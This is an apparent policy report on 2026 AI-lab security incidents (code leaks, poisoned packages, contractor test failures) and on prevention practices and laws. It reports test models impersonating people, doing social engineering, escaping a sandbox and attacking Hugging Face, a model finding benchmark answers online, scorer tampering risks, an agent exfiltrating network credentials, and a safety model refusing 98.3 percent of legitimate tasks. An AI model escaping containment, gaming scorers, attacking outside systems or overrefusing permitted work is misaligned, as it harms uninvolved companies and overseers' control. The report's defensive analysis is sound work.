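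A shared contractor can also spread a warning quickly. Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI about its incident two days later. If the labs had used separate contractors, OpenAI would have had to discover a similar mistake itself or read about Anthropic's.

Irregular said it had fixed the problems and was drafting standards for safe testing. Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code* quotes Irregular's argument that the incidents only demonstrate the need for rigorous testing. That is partly true, because the tests revealed behaviour that the labs needed to know about, but they also harmed companies that had never agreed to take part.

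The labs share responsibility with Irregular, because they supplied models with reduced safeguards and could have watched the runs. Katie Moussouris of the security company Luta Security told Osmonbekov she was "taken aback by how long it took them to detect" the behaviour. Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) acknowledged Irregular's mistake in a letter, but also asked about Meta's own containment, monitoring and rules for approving tests with fewer safeguards. Anthropic has said it will approach the fixes as if it were solely responsible. The contracts that divide liability between the labs and Irregular are not public.

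### Access to Mythos Preview through a contractor

A contractor can also weaken a lab's control over who uses its models. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would give a limited number of companies access to Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release. A small group in a private online forum gained access the same day.

SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the group got in with the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that did evaluation work for Anthropic. Fortune (2026) also reports that one member was a contractor. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the supplier's environment or affected its own systems.

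The group showed Bloomberg screenshots and gave a live demonstration, so the access was almost certainly real. The claim that the group used the model regularly but never for hacking has weaker support, because it comes from a single person familiar with the matter. Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) repeats that claim with the same attribution.

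Nothing suggests that the group obtained the model's weights, so Anthropic could end the access by cancelling the credentials. But the company had restricted the model because people might misuse it, and that restriction failed on the first day without anyone finding a technical flaw. A contractor that works for several labs may hold credentials for several unreleased models, which makes its employees' accounts especially valuable to an attacker.

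### How much access outside evaluators should have

Outsiders improved the public record of these incidents, even though the incidents might reasonably make a lab want fewer outsiders near its models. Wijk and colleagues gave a different account of what the agents at OpenAI were trying to do. Anthropic's own search missed its fourth incident, which the company found because it was preparing transcripts for METR. The Decoder reported that METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents.

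Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's premises for six days and took no payment for the assessment. OpenAI gave them unredacted transcripts but kept the right to remove any non-public information from their report. In return, they could state publicly whether OpenAI had removed anything important, and they wrote that it had not, except where noted. The arrangement protects a company's secrets fairly well, but readers have to trust the investigators' judgement about material that readers cannot see. Six days is also a short time for an event of this size, and the investigators did not examine OpenAI's own response.

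Anthropic has agreed to broader terms with METR. The investigation runs for eight weeks and can be extended by mutual agreement. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with METR.

Every extra reader adds some risk, since a transcript can contain answers to a test, details of a flaw at another company or signs of how a lab trains its models. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could study it, but in July it held back the rest to protect the victims. Publication can also make later tests less reliable, because a model trained on the transcript may recognise a similar test and behave better there than elsewhere.

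These risks depend heavily on the kind of access an evaluator has. An investigator who reads transcripts in a lab's office can leak what they remember or copy, but cannot give a model access to the internet. An evaluator who runs an unreleased model on outside machines with its safeguards off can harm strangers through a simple configuration error. The evidence from 2026 supports giving outsiders more access to transcripts and staff, while setting much stricter requirements for anyone who runs the models.

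Evaluators also have to keep their tasks confidential from the labs. An outside test is most informative when the lab has never seen the tasks and so cannot train a model on them, even by accident. An evaluator can therefore have wide access to a model without sharing its answer key with the lab.

Both companies have begun to tighten the rules for outside testing. Anthropic has set requirements that partners must meet before they run its unreleased models without cyber safeguards, and OpenAI said in August that it would review how it handles isolation, credentials and monitoring in outside tests. Small research groups may not be able to afford to meet strict requirements, which could shift more of the work to a few well-funded contractors. A mistake at one of them would again affect several labs at once.

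## Practices that would have prevented or contained these incidents

Well-known security practices could have stopped many of the 2026 incidents or limited the damage. A short script would have caught the Claude Code source map, and a one-day wait before installing new packages would almost certainly have kept both poisoned libraries out of OpenAI. Every practice also has drawbacks and can fail, and several of those failures happened in 2026.

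### Checking a package before release

A release check should examine the finished package, because that is what users receive. Xie points out that a check of the repository would have missed the Claude Code source map, because the file was created during the build.

The most important choice is whether to list the files to exclude from a package or the files to include. Baldwin's *Publishing what you mean to publish* shows how an exclusion list can fail. A programmer keeps passwords in `production.json` and lists that file in `.gitignore`, which keeps it out of the code repository. npm also follows `.gitignore`, but only if the project has no `.npmignore`. When a colleague adds an empty `.npmignore`, npm uses that file instead and publishes the passwords.

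If a developer forgets to update an exclusion list, a private file can be exposed without anyone noticing, because the program still works. With an allowed list, the same mistake leaves out a file the program needs, so the program breaks when someone tests it. Allowed lists fit Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of no access by default, which Hegelich and colleagues quote as "permission rather than exclusion". Baldwin calls an allowed list by far the safest method, but when he wrote, only 57,000 of npm's roughly half a million packages used one.

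An allowlist can also let unwanted files through, because an entry that names a folder includes everything inside it, according to npm's *Files & Ignores*. If the list contains `dist/` and the build puts `cli.js.map` next to `cli.js` in that folder, npm publishes both. The release check should therefore compare the package with a list of exact file names.

Suppose a team publishes a harness as four files, and its last release was 13.3 MB, roughly the size of Claude Code's package. This script opens the finished archive and applies three rules:

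```python
import sys, tarfile

ALLOWED = {"package.json", "README.md", "LICENSE.md", "cli.js"}
LAST_SIZE = 13.3    # megabytes, from the last approved release
MAX_GROWTH = 1.2    # allow 20 percent

problems, size = [], 0
with tarfile.open(sys.argv[1]) as package:
    for item in package:
        name = item.name.removeprefix("package/")
        text = package.extractfile(item).read()
        size += item.size / 1_000_000
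        if name not in ALLOWED:
            problems.append(f"not on the list: {name}")
        if name.endswith(".map") or b'"sourcesContent"' in text:
            problems.append(f"source map: {name}")

if size > LAST_SIZE * MAX_GROWTH:
    problems.append(f"grew from {LAST_SIZE} to {size:.1f} MB")
if problems:
    sys.exit("\n".join(problems))
```

If the build adds a 59.8 MB source map, the script stops the release and prints:

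```
not on the list: cli.js.map
source map: cli.js.map
grew from 13.3 to 73.1 MB
```

The rules overlap on purpose. A hurried programmer might add `cli.js.map` to the allowed list to clear the first error, but the release would still fail. A build can also embed the map in `cli.js` in an encoded form that the script's text search would miss. The encoding makes the map about a third larger, so `cli.js` would grow by roughly 80 MB and exceed the size limit.

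The script would miss a small secret inside a file that belongs in the package, such as the name of an unannounced model in `cli.js`. Xie's more thorough tool also looks for passwords and private keys. It found every type of flaw planted in seven small test projects, including a reconstruction of the Claude Code leak, and raised two false alarms. Xie warns that real projects will contain subtler mistakes, so the tool may catch a smaller share.

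NodeSource recommends four measures: blocking source maps automatically, excluding them by name, turning them off in production builds, and reviewing the package by hand. The automatic block is the strongest because the exclusion and the build setting can both stop working without anyone noticing, and the failure at Anthropic was in a manual step. A company that wants source maps for debugging can store them privately.

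### A second person's approval

npm, which GitHub owns, now has a built-in way to add an approval. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) announced it on 22 May, almost two months after the leak. The build uploads a package to a queue, and nobody can install it until a maintainer approves it with two-factor authentication, a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone. According to npm's *Staged publishing*, the maintainer can download the waiting package first. The team in the example could run its script on that download and so check exactly the file that users will get.

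The feature does not guarantee that two people look at a release. npm's guide does not require the approver to be someone other than the person who staged the package, and a single two-factor check can approve up to 100 packages. Saltzer and Schroeder preferred protection that needs "two keys to unlock it", but a company that wants this must set its own rule for who approves a release.

A person who approves releases as frequent as Claude Code's may start approving them without reading them, as users can with permission requests. The script should do the routine checks and show the approver only what has changed.

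npm has also scanned new packages for malware since July. GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026) gives a typical delay of about five minutes. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) adds that maintainers cannot approve a staged package until the scan ends. This helps against poisoned packages, but it probably would not have stopped the Claude Code leak, because a source map is not malware.

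### Exact versions and a waiting period

Pinning means specifying one exact version of a component. OpenAI had not done this in its Mac-signing workflow before the Axios attack. But a pinned component gets no security fixes until someone updates it, and the update can bring in a malicious version if one is available at the time.

Waiting before installing new package releases reduces that risk. In September 2025, an attacker published malicious versions of chalk, debug and about a dozen other packages, which together had more than 2 billion downloads a week. npm removed them after roughly two hours. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites this case and a review of 21 well-known supply-chain incidents between 2018 and 2026, and concludes that waiting could have filtered out most of the short-lived malicious releases.

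Some tools now wait by default. In the table, pnpm is an alternative to npm's installation tool, and Dependabot is GitHub's service for proposing updates. The dates for npm and pnpm come from Stephane Robert's blog.

| Tool | Wait before using a new version | Scripts that run during installation |
|---|---|---|
| npm 12 | None, unless the user sets one | Off by default since July 2026 |
| pnpm 11 | 24 hours | Off by default since January 2025 |
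| Dependabot | Three days, except for security updates | Not applicable |

GitHub warns that waiting before installing new package versions does little against a dormant backdoor, sabotage by a maintainer or a compromised build system. The warning about build systems seems too broad, since a one-day wait would have blocked the TanStack packages too. Whether a wait works depends more on how quickly somebody spots the malicious version than on how the attackers published it.

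Waiting to install new packages helps only if somebody examines them in the meantime. If every company waited three days and relied on victims to raise the alarm, attacks would just start three days later. Researchers and automated scanners reduce this problem because they can study a package without using it in a product.

The main drawback of waiting to install new releases is that security fixes are delayed too. Dependabot exempts security updates from the wait, and npm lets users exempt chosen packages and warns them when the wait blocks a fix. But an exemption for security updates works only if someone has labelled the update correctly. The developers of the image library behind the break-in at OpenAI's forum had not done this. An exempted fix has also had no more scrutiny than any other new release. When attackers are already exploiting a flaw, installing the fix immediately is usually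 less risky than waiting.

Turning off installation scripts removes a common way for malware to start. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) describes a related change that stops npm from fetching dependencies directly from Git repositories unless the user allows it. Such dependencies could previously run code even with scripts turned off. Developers have to individually approve some popular packages that need scripts to finish their setup. Malware in a package's ordinary code can still run when a program uses the package.

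### Publishing credentials and signing keys

GitHub calls removing long-lived credentials from build pipelines the "number one thing you can do" against these attacks. Builds can use temporary tokens instead. The Hacker News (2026) reports that npm is phasing out tokens that bypass two-factor authentication.

At TanStack, malware used a temporary token during a build to publish 84 malicious versions. If that token had been limited to staged publishing, the versions would have waited in a queue for a maintainer's approval. npm now recommends this limit but warns that staging alone does not make an account more secure. Maintainers also have to turn off direct publishing, or an attacker can bypass the queue.

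In June, GitHub also restricted the route the TanStack attacker had used to get from the test to the release build. Less trusted tests can no longer change the stored files they share with other build processes.

These measures help less when attackers control a maintainer's computer, as they did with Axios. Adventures in Nodeland argues that a signed release does not show whether the person who published it was "in control of their own actions". Requiring a second maintainer to approve releases from a different computer would have been a better defence, but many open-source projects have only one active maintainer and could not easily follow that rule.

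Secret scanning searches code for passwords, keys and certificates that should not be there. A scan for certificate files could have flagged the signing certificates in OpenAI's repositories before the TanStack malware reached them. Scanners detect common formats but can miss unusual ones, and they sometimes flag fake passwords that programmers use in tests. When a scan finds a real credential, the company has to replace it, because deleting it from the current files leaves it in the repository's history.

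Signing keys need to be better separated from the build process than OpenAI's were at the time of the Axios attack. It is safer to build the app on one system and sign it on another. The signing system installs no outside packages and returns signatures without releasing the key. Malware in the build could then request a signature but could not steal the key and use it for months.

The signing system can still sign a malicious app if the build sends it one, so it should accept only releases that have passed the package check and received their second approval. This slows urgent releases, and somebody has to be available to approve them at night.

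### Access to internal code

Separate sign-on for public-facing systems would have blocked the path from OpenAI's forum to its monorepo, though employees can undo the separation by reusing a password. A shared sign-on system is more convenient and can give much the same protection if every service correctly rejects tokens issued for another service.

Giving employees access only to the repositories they need for their current projects limits what an attacker can open with a stolen account. This access expires unless someone renews it, because people who change teams rarely ask to have their old permissions removed. Keeping sensitive work in separate repositories makes these limits possible.

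The same limits should apply to an employee's coding agent, since the Hacktron researchers reached OpenAI's code through one. A company could give the agent access to only one project, even if the employee can open more. Hegelich and colleagues describe a worse case from late 2026, in which a defence contractor connected a personal coding agent with administrator credentials to an unclassified Pentagon network. The agent ran there for two months and sent passwords and a map of the network to an outside website.

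Limits on agents are more dependable when ordinary software outside the model enforces them. Hegelich and colleagues compared their own rule-based system with a small language model that judged each action. The small model blocked every attack in the test but also refused 98.3 percent of legitimate programming tasks, so its high block rate did not make it a useful safeguard. The rules blocked 93.9 percent of attacks on a first trial and refused no legitimate tasks. The researchers also designed the test themselves, and a larger model might judge better.

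The operating system can enforce such limits too. *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (Gore, 2026) describes a harness with a sandbox and other protections built in, which developers install with one command. It matched the best-protected commercial agent in the study on the 23 basic tests. In OpenAI's TanStack incident, new protections had not yet reached two employees' computers. A harness like this would bring its protections to every developer who installs it. However, it restricts only the agent's actions, so it would not help a developer who installs a poisoned package from an ordinary command line.

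Logs should record which files each person and agent reads, because an intruder in a monorepo mostly reads files. Monitoring should also examine actions together. In another test by Hegelich and colleagues, a policy that judged every step on its own missed 4 of 12 multi-step attacks because each step looked acceptable. A useful alert would trigger when one account opened files from thirty unrelated projects in an hour, though new team members may trigger it too. Detailed logs of what employees read also raise privacy concerns. Someone must also have the authority to act on the logs, as OpenAI's unheeded alert in June showed.

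### Boundaries for model tests

Network limits should be enforced outside the machine where the tested model runs, so that a model that takes over the machine cannot remove them. Before each run, a small program inside the machine should try to reach several internet addresses, and the test should not start if any attempt succeeds. This check takes seconds and would have exposed the open connection at Irregular.

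It would not have stopped the ExploitGym escape, which went through the package service. Any service a model can reach is part of the boundary and needs the same protection as the rest of it. A safer package service would hold a fixed set of files and have no internet connection. Researchers would have to add missing packages by hand, which would slow their work.

OpenAI has since planned research-wide network protections, tighter confinement of running code, regular automated security tests and better monitoring. The regular tests may be the most valuable of these measures as models improve. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* draws similar lessons and adds that investigators should not assume their tools will work on real attack code. Hugging Face ran into this problem when commercial models refused to analyse its logs. A lab can test its investigation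 tools on such material in advance.

Scorers and answers need to be on a separate machine from the model. The model should finish its work and lose access to the test environment before another system copies the result, runs the hidden tests and records a score. The model then cannot read or change the scorer during the run. It could still produce a file designed to interfere with the scorer, so the scoring machine should treat the model's work as untrusted code. Separation also doesn't stop a model from finding answers on a public website, as Kimi K3 did, so someone has to search the permitted sites for the answers before the test.

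Anthropic and Irregular each failed to notice that the test machines were online. A written agreement should name the person who checks isolation before each run and the person at the lab who receives the result. It should also specify who watches the test, who can stop it, and how soon each side must report a problem.

Two independent checks are much more reliable than one. If each party would miss an open connection once in 20 checks, and they check independently, both would miss it once in 400. But if each assumes the other has checked, nobody checks. The agreement therefore has to require evidence, such as a dated record of the failed connection attempts, and not just a promise that the environment is isolated.

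### Responding to a leak

A company that publishes private code by mistake should assume that others have it. npm's archived post *Oh no! I accidentally published private data to the public registry!* explains that several thousand outside copies of the registry received each new package within two or three seconds.

The company should therefore replace credentials first, even before removing the package. It should replace every credential the attackers could have reached, to avoid Grafana's mistake. GitHub now has a tool that cancels all of one user's credentials at once. Cancelling keys quickly can stop a working product, so companies need a record of what depends on each key before an emergency.

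Removing the package is still worthwhile because it prevents some further downloads. According to npm, a maintainer can withdraw a new release within 72 hours if no other package depends on it. After that, the package must also have a single owner and fewer than 300 downloads in the past week, which would rule out a popular product like Claude Code. Deprecating a package only adds a warning and leaves the files available.

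The company should next repair whatever relied on secrecy. After the Claude Code leak, that meant changing any decoy tools that outsiders could now recognise and looking for flaws in the permission code before attackers found them. Engineers should search the leaked version, because that is what outsiders are reading. Although a new password can restore security, the company should retire any test tasks whose answers leaked, because nothing can reliably make a model forget answers it was trained on.

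Users need to know which versions were affected, what was in them and what to do. OpenAI informed its users fairly well after the Axios attack. It listed the first safe version of each app and warned people not to install its software from emails, advertisements or third-party sites. After its own leak, Anthropic told customers in a brief statement that their data was safe, but a prompt warning about fake copies of the leaked program could also have helped. Cherny told ITPro that Anthropic had made "a few improvements to the automation" after the leak, with more to come.

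Outside investigators can make a company's account of an incident more credible. OpenAI asked the security company CrowdStrike to check its understanding of what the models had done in OpenAI's and Hugging Face's networks. A company should still publish the basic facts before the investigation ends, and correct them later if necessary.

### The case for publishing client harnesses

If a company publishes the source code of its client harness, that code can no longer be leaked. The company still has to protect its servers, unreleased work and credentials, but it no longer has to keep the code of a program installed on users' computers secret. OpenAI already does this with Codex CLI.

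If labs published their harness code, programmers would also be less likely to leave code names or internal addresses in it, knowing that strangers would read it. Users could check what the program sends, so a marker like the one in Claude Code would be hard to hide. Outside researchers could report flaws in the permission code without waiting for an accidental leak.

NodeSource reports that Claude Code's requests carry a code intended to prove that they come from the genuine program. Publishing the client's source would make this code easier to imitate, although a determined imitator can already study the copy that every user has. Checks on accounts and behaviour run on Anthropic's servers and should stay effective longer.

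Rivals would probably gain little from the code, because models performed similarly in different harnesses in Liu and Han's tests. They would gain more from seeing unfinished features. A company can keep those from rivals by developing them privately and publishing the code when it releases them, though keeping two versions in sync takes work. Attackers could also read the code, and a small company without enough staff to handle outside reports might be worse off if it published.

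A public client that relies on private servers can also become less open than it appears, as Codex has since OpenAI began supplying its prompts from a server. If a company moved most of its harness to its servers, users would learn very little from the published part. Google's move to Antigravity CLI suggests that companies still have strong commercial reasons to keep a harness private.

Security is a good reason to publish harness code, especially the parts that handle permissions, sandboxing and data sent to the company. A company unwilling to publish everything could start with those parts, which users rely on most. It should publish a reviewed copy of the current code without the change history, which may still contain passwords deleted from the code years ago.

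## What security standards and laws ask of AI labs

Most of the practices that could have prevented the 2026 incidents are voluntary for AI labs. The main AI security standards and laws focus on model weights, not code. California's law was the only one of three similar state AI laws in force for the whole year, and it did not require Anthropic to report the Claude Code leak or OpenAI to report the theft of credentials from its repositories.

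### RAND's security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, is the usual yardstick. It defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each matched to a more capable kind of attacker. RAND chose to focus on weights because a thief who has them needs little more than the model's architecture and some computing power to run it, whereas rebuilding the model would take the original data, methods and training budget. RAND put the cost of the computing power at less than $0.005 per thousand tokens.

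Weights are also easier to guard than most secrets, because they take up terabytes and few people need to read them directly. An engineer can memorize a model's architecture and leave with it. RAND acknowledged that source code matters to security but left it outside the scope of its report.

Security measures designed for model weights may do little to protect code. If a lab let only 1 gigabyte a day leave its servers, copying 1 terabyte of weights would take 1,000 days, but copying a file the size of the Claude Code source map (59.8 MB) would take under an hour and a half, and copying a password would be almost instant.

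*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's security levels to the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems, such as "scaffolding and harnesses". The table shows the attackers at each level and some of the measures the paper adds.

| Level | Attackers | Rough resources for one operation | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|---|
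| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Monitoring of important computers |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million | Formal compartments, pinned software versions |
| 4 | Leading state-backed groups | 100 people, a year, $10 million | No AI coding assistants that run on outside servers |
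| 5 | Top-priority state operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | No remote work on protected techniques |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published their report on 20 July, three days before the Hacktron researchers began work on OpenAI's forum. Experts consulted for the report had judged that even amateurs could feasibly exploit exposed credentials and misconfigurations or carry out software supply-chain attacks. These three problems account for much of what went wrong in 2026.

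*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay that argues for stronger protection, places the leading labs at roughly SL3. That may be right for their weights, but it looks too high for OpenAI's code. Three researchers reached the monorepo in about three days, and that amount of staff and time is closer to the second row of the table than the third. AI tools made them more capable than three people would be without them, but criminals can use such tools too. A lab can also deliberately set different levels for different secrets, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for techniques, an example from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues.

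Their extension still leaves gaps. It covers theft and leaks but not tampering, so it mostly doesn't apply to an altered harness or scorer. Test questions and answers don't clearly count as techniques that improve a model. Each company also decides which of its techniques deserve protection, and Anthropic could reasonably conclude that most of Claude Code's source does not, because harnesses changed scores so little in Liu and Han's tests.

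A third document, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, turns RAND's top security level into requirements for AI data centres. Data centres hold the model weights, but the 2026 code incidents mostly began in release pipelines, on employees' computers and on a supplier's server.

### NIST's framework covers code directly

The US standards agency NIST publishes broader guidance, the Secure Software Development Framework. In version 1.1, from 2022, practice PS.1 is to protect all forms of code from unauthorised access and tampering. It applies the principle of least privilege to source code, finished programs and configuration files, so that people and tools get only the access they need. Practice PO.5 covers the security of development environments, including programmers' computers. NIST proposed version 1.2 in December 2025.

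SP 800-218A, a supplement for generative AI, followed in 2024. It adds model weights and the data used for training and testing to the things a developer should protect. An evaluation's tasks and answers fit the description of testing data well.

NIST's guidance covers harness code, evaluation material and internal repositories. A company that followed it closely would have had to check who could read its monorepo and what its npm package contained. But the guidance describes good practice in general terms and leaves the methods to the developer. It is voluntary for most companies and does not require anyone to report leaks to a regulator.

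### The EU code asks whether a model was involved

The EU's AI Act requires companies to protect their most capable general-purpose models and the physical infrastructure they run on, and to report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives the details. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta declined, but the Act still applies to it.

The code's security commitment covers unauthorised access to models and model theft. Some measures in its Appendix 4, such as defences against intruders and insiders, would also protect repositories. The most specific measures concern "unreleased model parameters", meaning weights.

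Most of the reporting questions here depend on Measure 9.3, which gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including the theft of weights. Nobody has shown that a model caused the Claude Code leak or the theft of OpenAI's credentials, so neither fits that description. The attack on Hugging Face fits much better because OpenAI's own models carried it out.

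### Three state laws with nearly the same clause

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it places additional duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same thresholds. New York amended its law to bring it closer to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

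All three laws require developers to report a "critical safety incident". Each law's list of these incidents begins with unauthorised access to, changes to, or theft of a frontier model's weights "that results in death or bodily injury".

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety framework from 2028 |
| Clause that defines a reportable incident | § 22757.11(d) | § 1420(4) | Section 5 |
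| Deadline for a report | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours after learning enough for a reasonable belief |
| Clause on protecting weights | § 22757.12(a)(7) | § 1421(1)(g) | Section 10(a)(7) |
| Claude Code leak reportable? | No | No | No |
| Theft of repository credentials reportable? | No | No | No |

The last two rows apply each law's wording to the facts, regardless of date. Neither incident is known to have involved weights, and neither injured anyone. Even the theft of all of a lab's weights would not trigger the first clause unless someone was hurt as a result. Any injury would probably come months after the theft, too late for a report to help contain the damage.

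The Hugging Face attack is harder to classify. The laws also count harm from a "catastrophic risk" as an incident, and their examples include a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. But the risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, and OpenAI has disclosed nothing close to that scale.

Another kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception doesn't count if it occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it. ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so the exclusion might not apply, but there would still have to be evidence of both the deception and the increased risk. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, so the public may never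 learn whether OpenAI filed one.

Each law also requires large developers to publish a safety framework, which must describe how they secure "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised changes or transfer. None of the three defines "unreleased". The word clearly covers the weights of a model still in testing, but it is less clear whether it covers Claude's weights, which Anthropic keeps private while selling access to the model.

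The framework rules cover evaluation tooling indirectly. The framework must describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. A lab could hardly do that properly without discussing its test environments. From 2028, Illinois will also require a yearly independent audit of compliance with the framework rules. An auditor might therefore examine a sandbox but would have no obvious reason to examine an npm package.

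These duties fall on companies that train frontier models. A testing contractor such as Irregular, whose open connection led to incidents at three labs, has no duties of its own under these laws. Other laws can still apply to a leak. The duties in the New York act add to existing ones (Section 1424), so a company that exposed customers' personal data could have to notify those customers under privacy law.

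### What the labs have promised

Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 Security Standard in May 2025 to make model weights harder to steal. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the company's February 2026 risk report describes limits on outgoing data and a list of approved programs, with all others blocked. The data limits suit very large files. The approved list could stop some malware, but a poisoned JavaScript package may run inside an approved program. Anthropic has also published a security roadmap. The essay credits the company for its openness but reads the roadmap as evidence of a wide gap between its current protection and its goal for the following year.

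The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends security levels based on what a model can do, from roughly SL2 for a model that could give substantial help with weapons of mass destruction to SL4 for one that could fully automate AI research. These levels are again meant to prevent the theft of weights, and little of the framework would apply to a leaked harness or training method.

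OpenAI has also tied its commitments to models. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets the California law and the EU code, covers models it has released and, for some risks, models it uses internally. Its older *Preparedness Framework* requires extra safeguards during development for models that reach "Critical" capability, even if OpenAI never releases them.

That threshold became relevant in August, when OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because of the model's "critical" cyber capabilities. TechSpot reports that the company also paused some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested safeguards on smaller ones.

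eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes a new OpenAI rule from the same month, under which the company halts a process if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a security alert is a false alarm. In June, the on-call team had let an ExploitGym run continue after a genuine alert. Staff now have to justify continuing a run rather than stopping it. The rule's weak point is that a team under deadline pressure can persuade itself that an alert is false.

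In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI disclosed that a research model had gained limited internet access and that the company had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model needs one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release.

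Of the labs' published promises, these come closest to covering the software around a model, but their value depends on enforcement. The ExploitGym sandbox was also supposed to be closed except for one internal service, and the September lapse came after OpenAI had promised tighter controls. OpenAI now has its strongest models continually test the containment, which is sensible because a written rule can't reveal a gap that nobody has noticed.

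### OpenAI's security sprints

OpenAI has also put more people on security. AsiaOne reports that Thibault Sottiaux, a senior product executive, heads an effort to secure the company's internal systems and that he reassigned a quarter of its production engineers in August. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026), OpenAI said on 2 November that 25 percent of its product engineers had taken part in a sprint to find and fix weaknesses. The two accounts probably describe the same effort, in which case the reassignment was temporary.

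The company announced another sprint the same day, in which researchers from an outside firm, Cathedral Systems, will work with its teams and models. It gave no start date. It also plans to more than quadruple its rewards for critical security flaws, but did not give the new amounts. Larger rewards may attract better researchers, but they will not bring in reports about systems the programme excludes, as it excluded the forum where the Hacktron researchers started.

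A sprint can quickly clear a backlog of known weaknesses, but keeping new ones out takes routine work. Reuters' sources said OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of the internal environments where it tests models. According to EconoTimes, the company replied that its internal tools now get regular reviews. Outsiders cannot check this, and none of the three state laws specifically requires such reviews.

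### Should the rules cover tooling?

Supporters of wider rules can point out that leaked code can expose safeguards and credentials, possibly including credentials for the systems that store weights. If a law applies only after weights have been taken, the authorities get no warning of the earlier steps.

Stolen methods can also be worth more than a stolen model, because a rival can use them in every model it builds afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, a rival that stole two years of progress would need an eighth as much computing power to reach the same result. This argument supports protecting the training methods in a monorepo, but it is much weaker for a coding harness, whose main ideas are already public.

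Opponents worry first that labs would file too many reports. Programmers often put a password in the wrong file or give a colleague too much access, and most of these mistakes harm nobody. Suppose labs had to report them all and filed 500 reports a year, five of them serious, to an office that could investigate 50. If the office chose at random, it would investigate one serious case every two years on average. Under a narrower rule that produced 50 reports a year, four of them serious, it could investigate them all. A real office would not choose at random, but sorting 500 reports also takes time.

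Wider rules could also discourage openness. OpenAI publishes the same kind of code as Claude Code's source, so it would make no sense to treat that source as a dangerous secret. A company that had to guard its harness by law might stop publishing it. The burden on small open-source projects is a lesser concern, as long as any new duty keeps the existing thresholds for computing power and revenue.

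Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which techniques labs should keep secret, and say that whether to share or control them is highly contested. Their experts mostly agreed that strict security is costly, but disagreed about whether the benefits justify the cost in a given company. *Closing the AI Security Gap* suggests that, as a modest first step, labs extend their inventories of internal models to other valuable assets, such as training data and proprietary algorithms, and then decide which need more protection.

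It makes more sense to base reporting duties on what an intruder could reach than on what kind of file leaked. A duty could apply when someone gains unauthorised access to weights, an unreleased model, or a credential or signing key that would let them alter software used by many people. OpenAI would then have had to report the TanStack theft if the attackers could have used OpenAI's signing certificates, and Anthropic would have had to report the outsiders' use of Mythos Preview. The Claude Code leak would still not qualify, which seems right for a mistake that exposed a client program and, by Anthropic's account, no credentials. A separate duty could cover models that attack real systems during tests, as the EU code already does in part.

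States could get some of this without new legislation, because a large developer has to comply with the safety framework it publishes. If a lab wrote protections for its repositories and test machines into that framework, the state could enforce them. In New York, the attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. But enforcement also gives a cautious company a reason to promise as little as the law allows.
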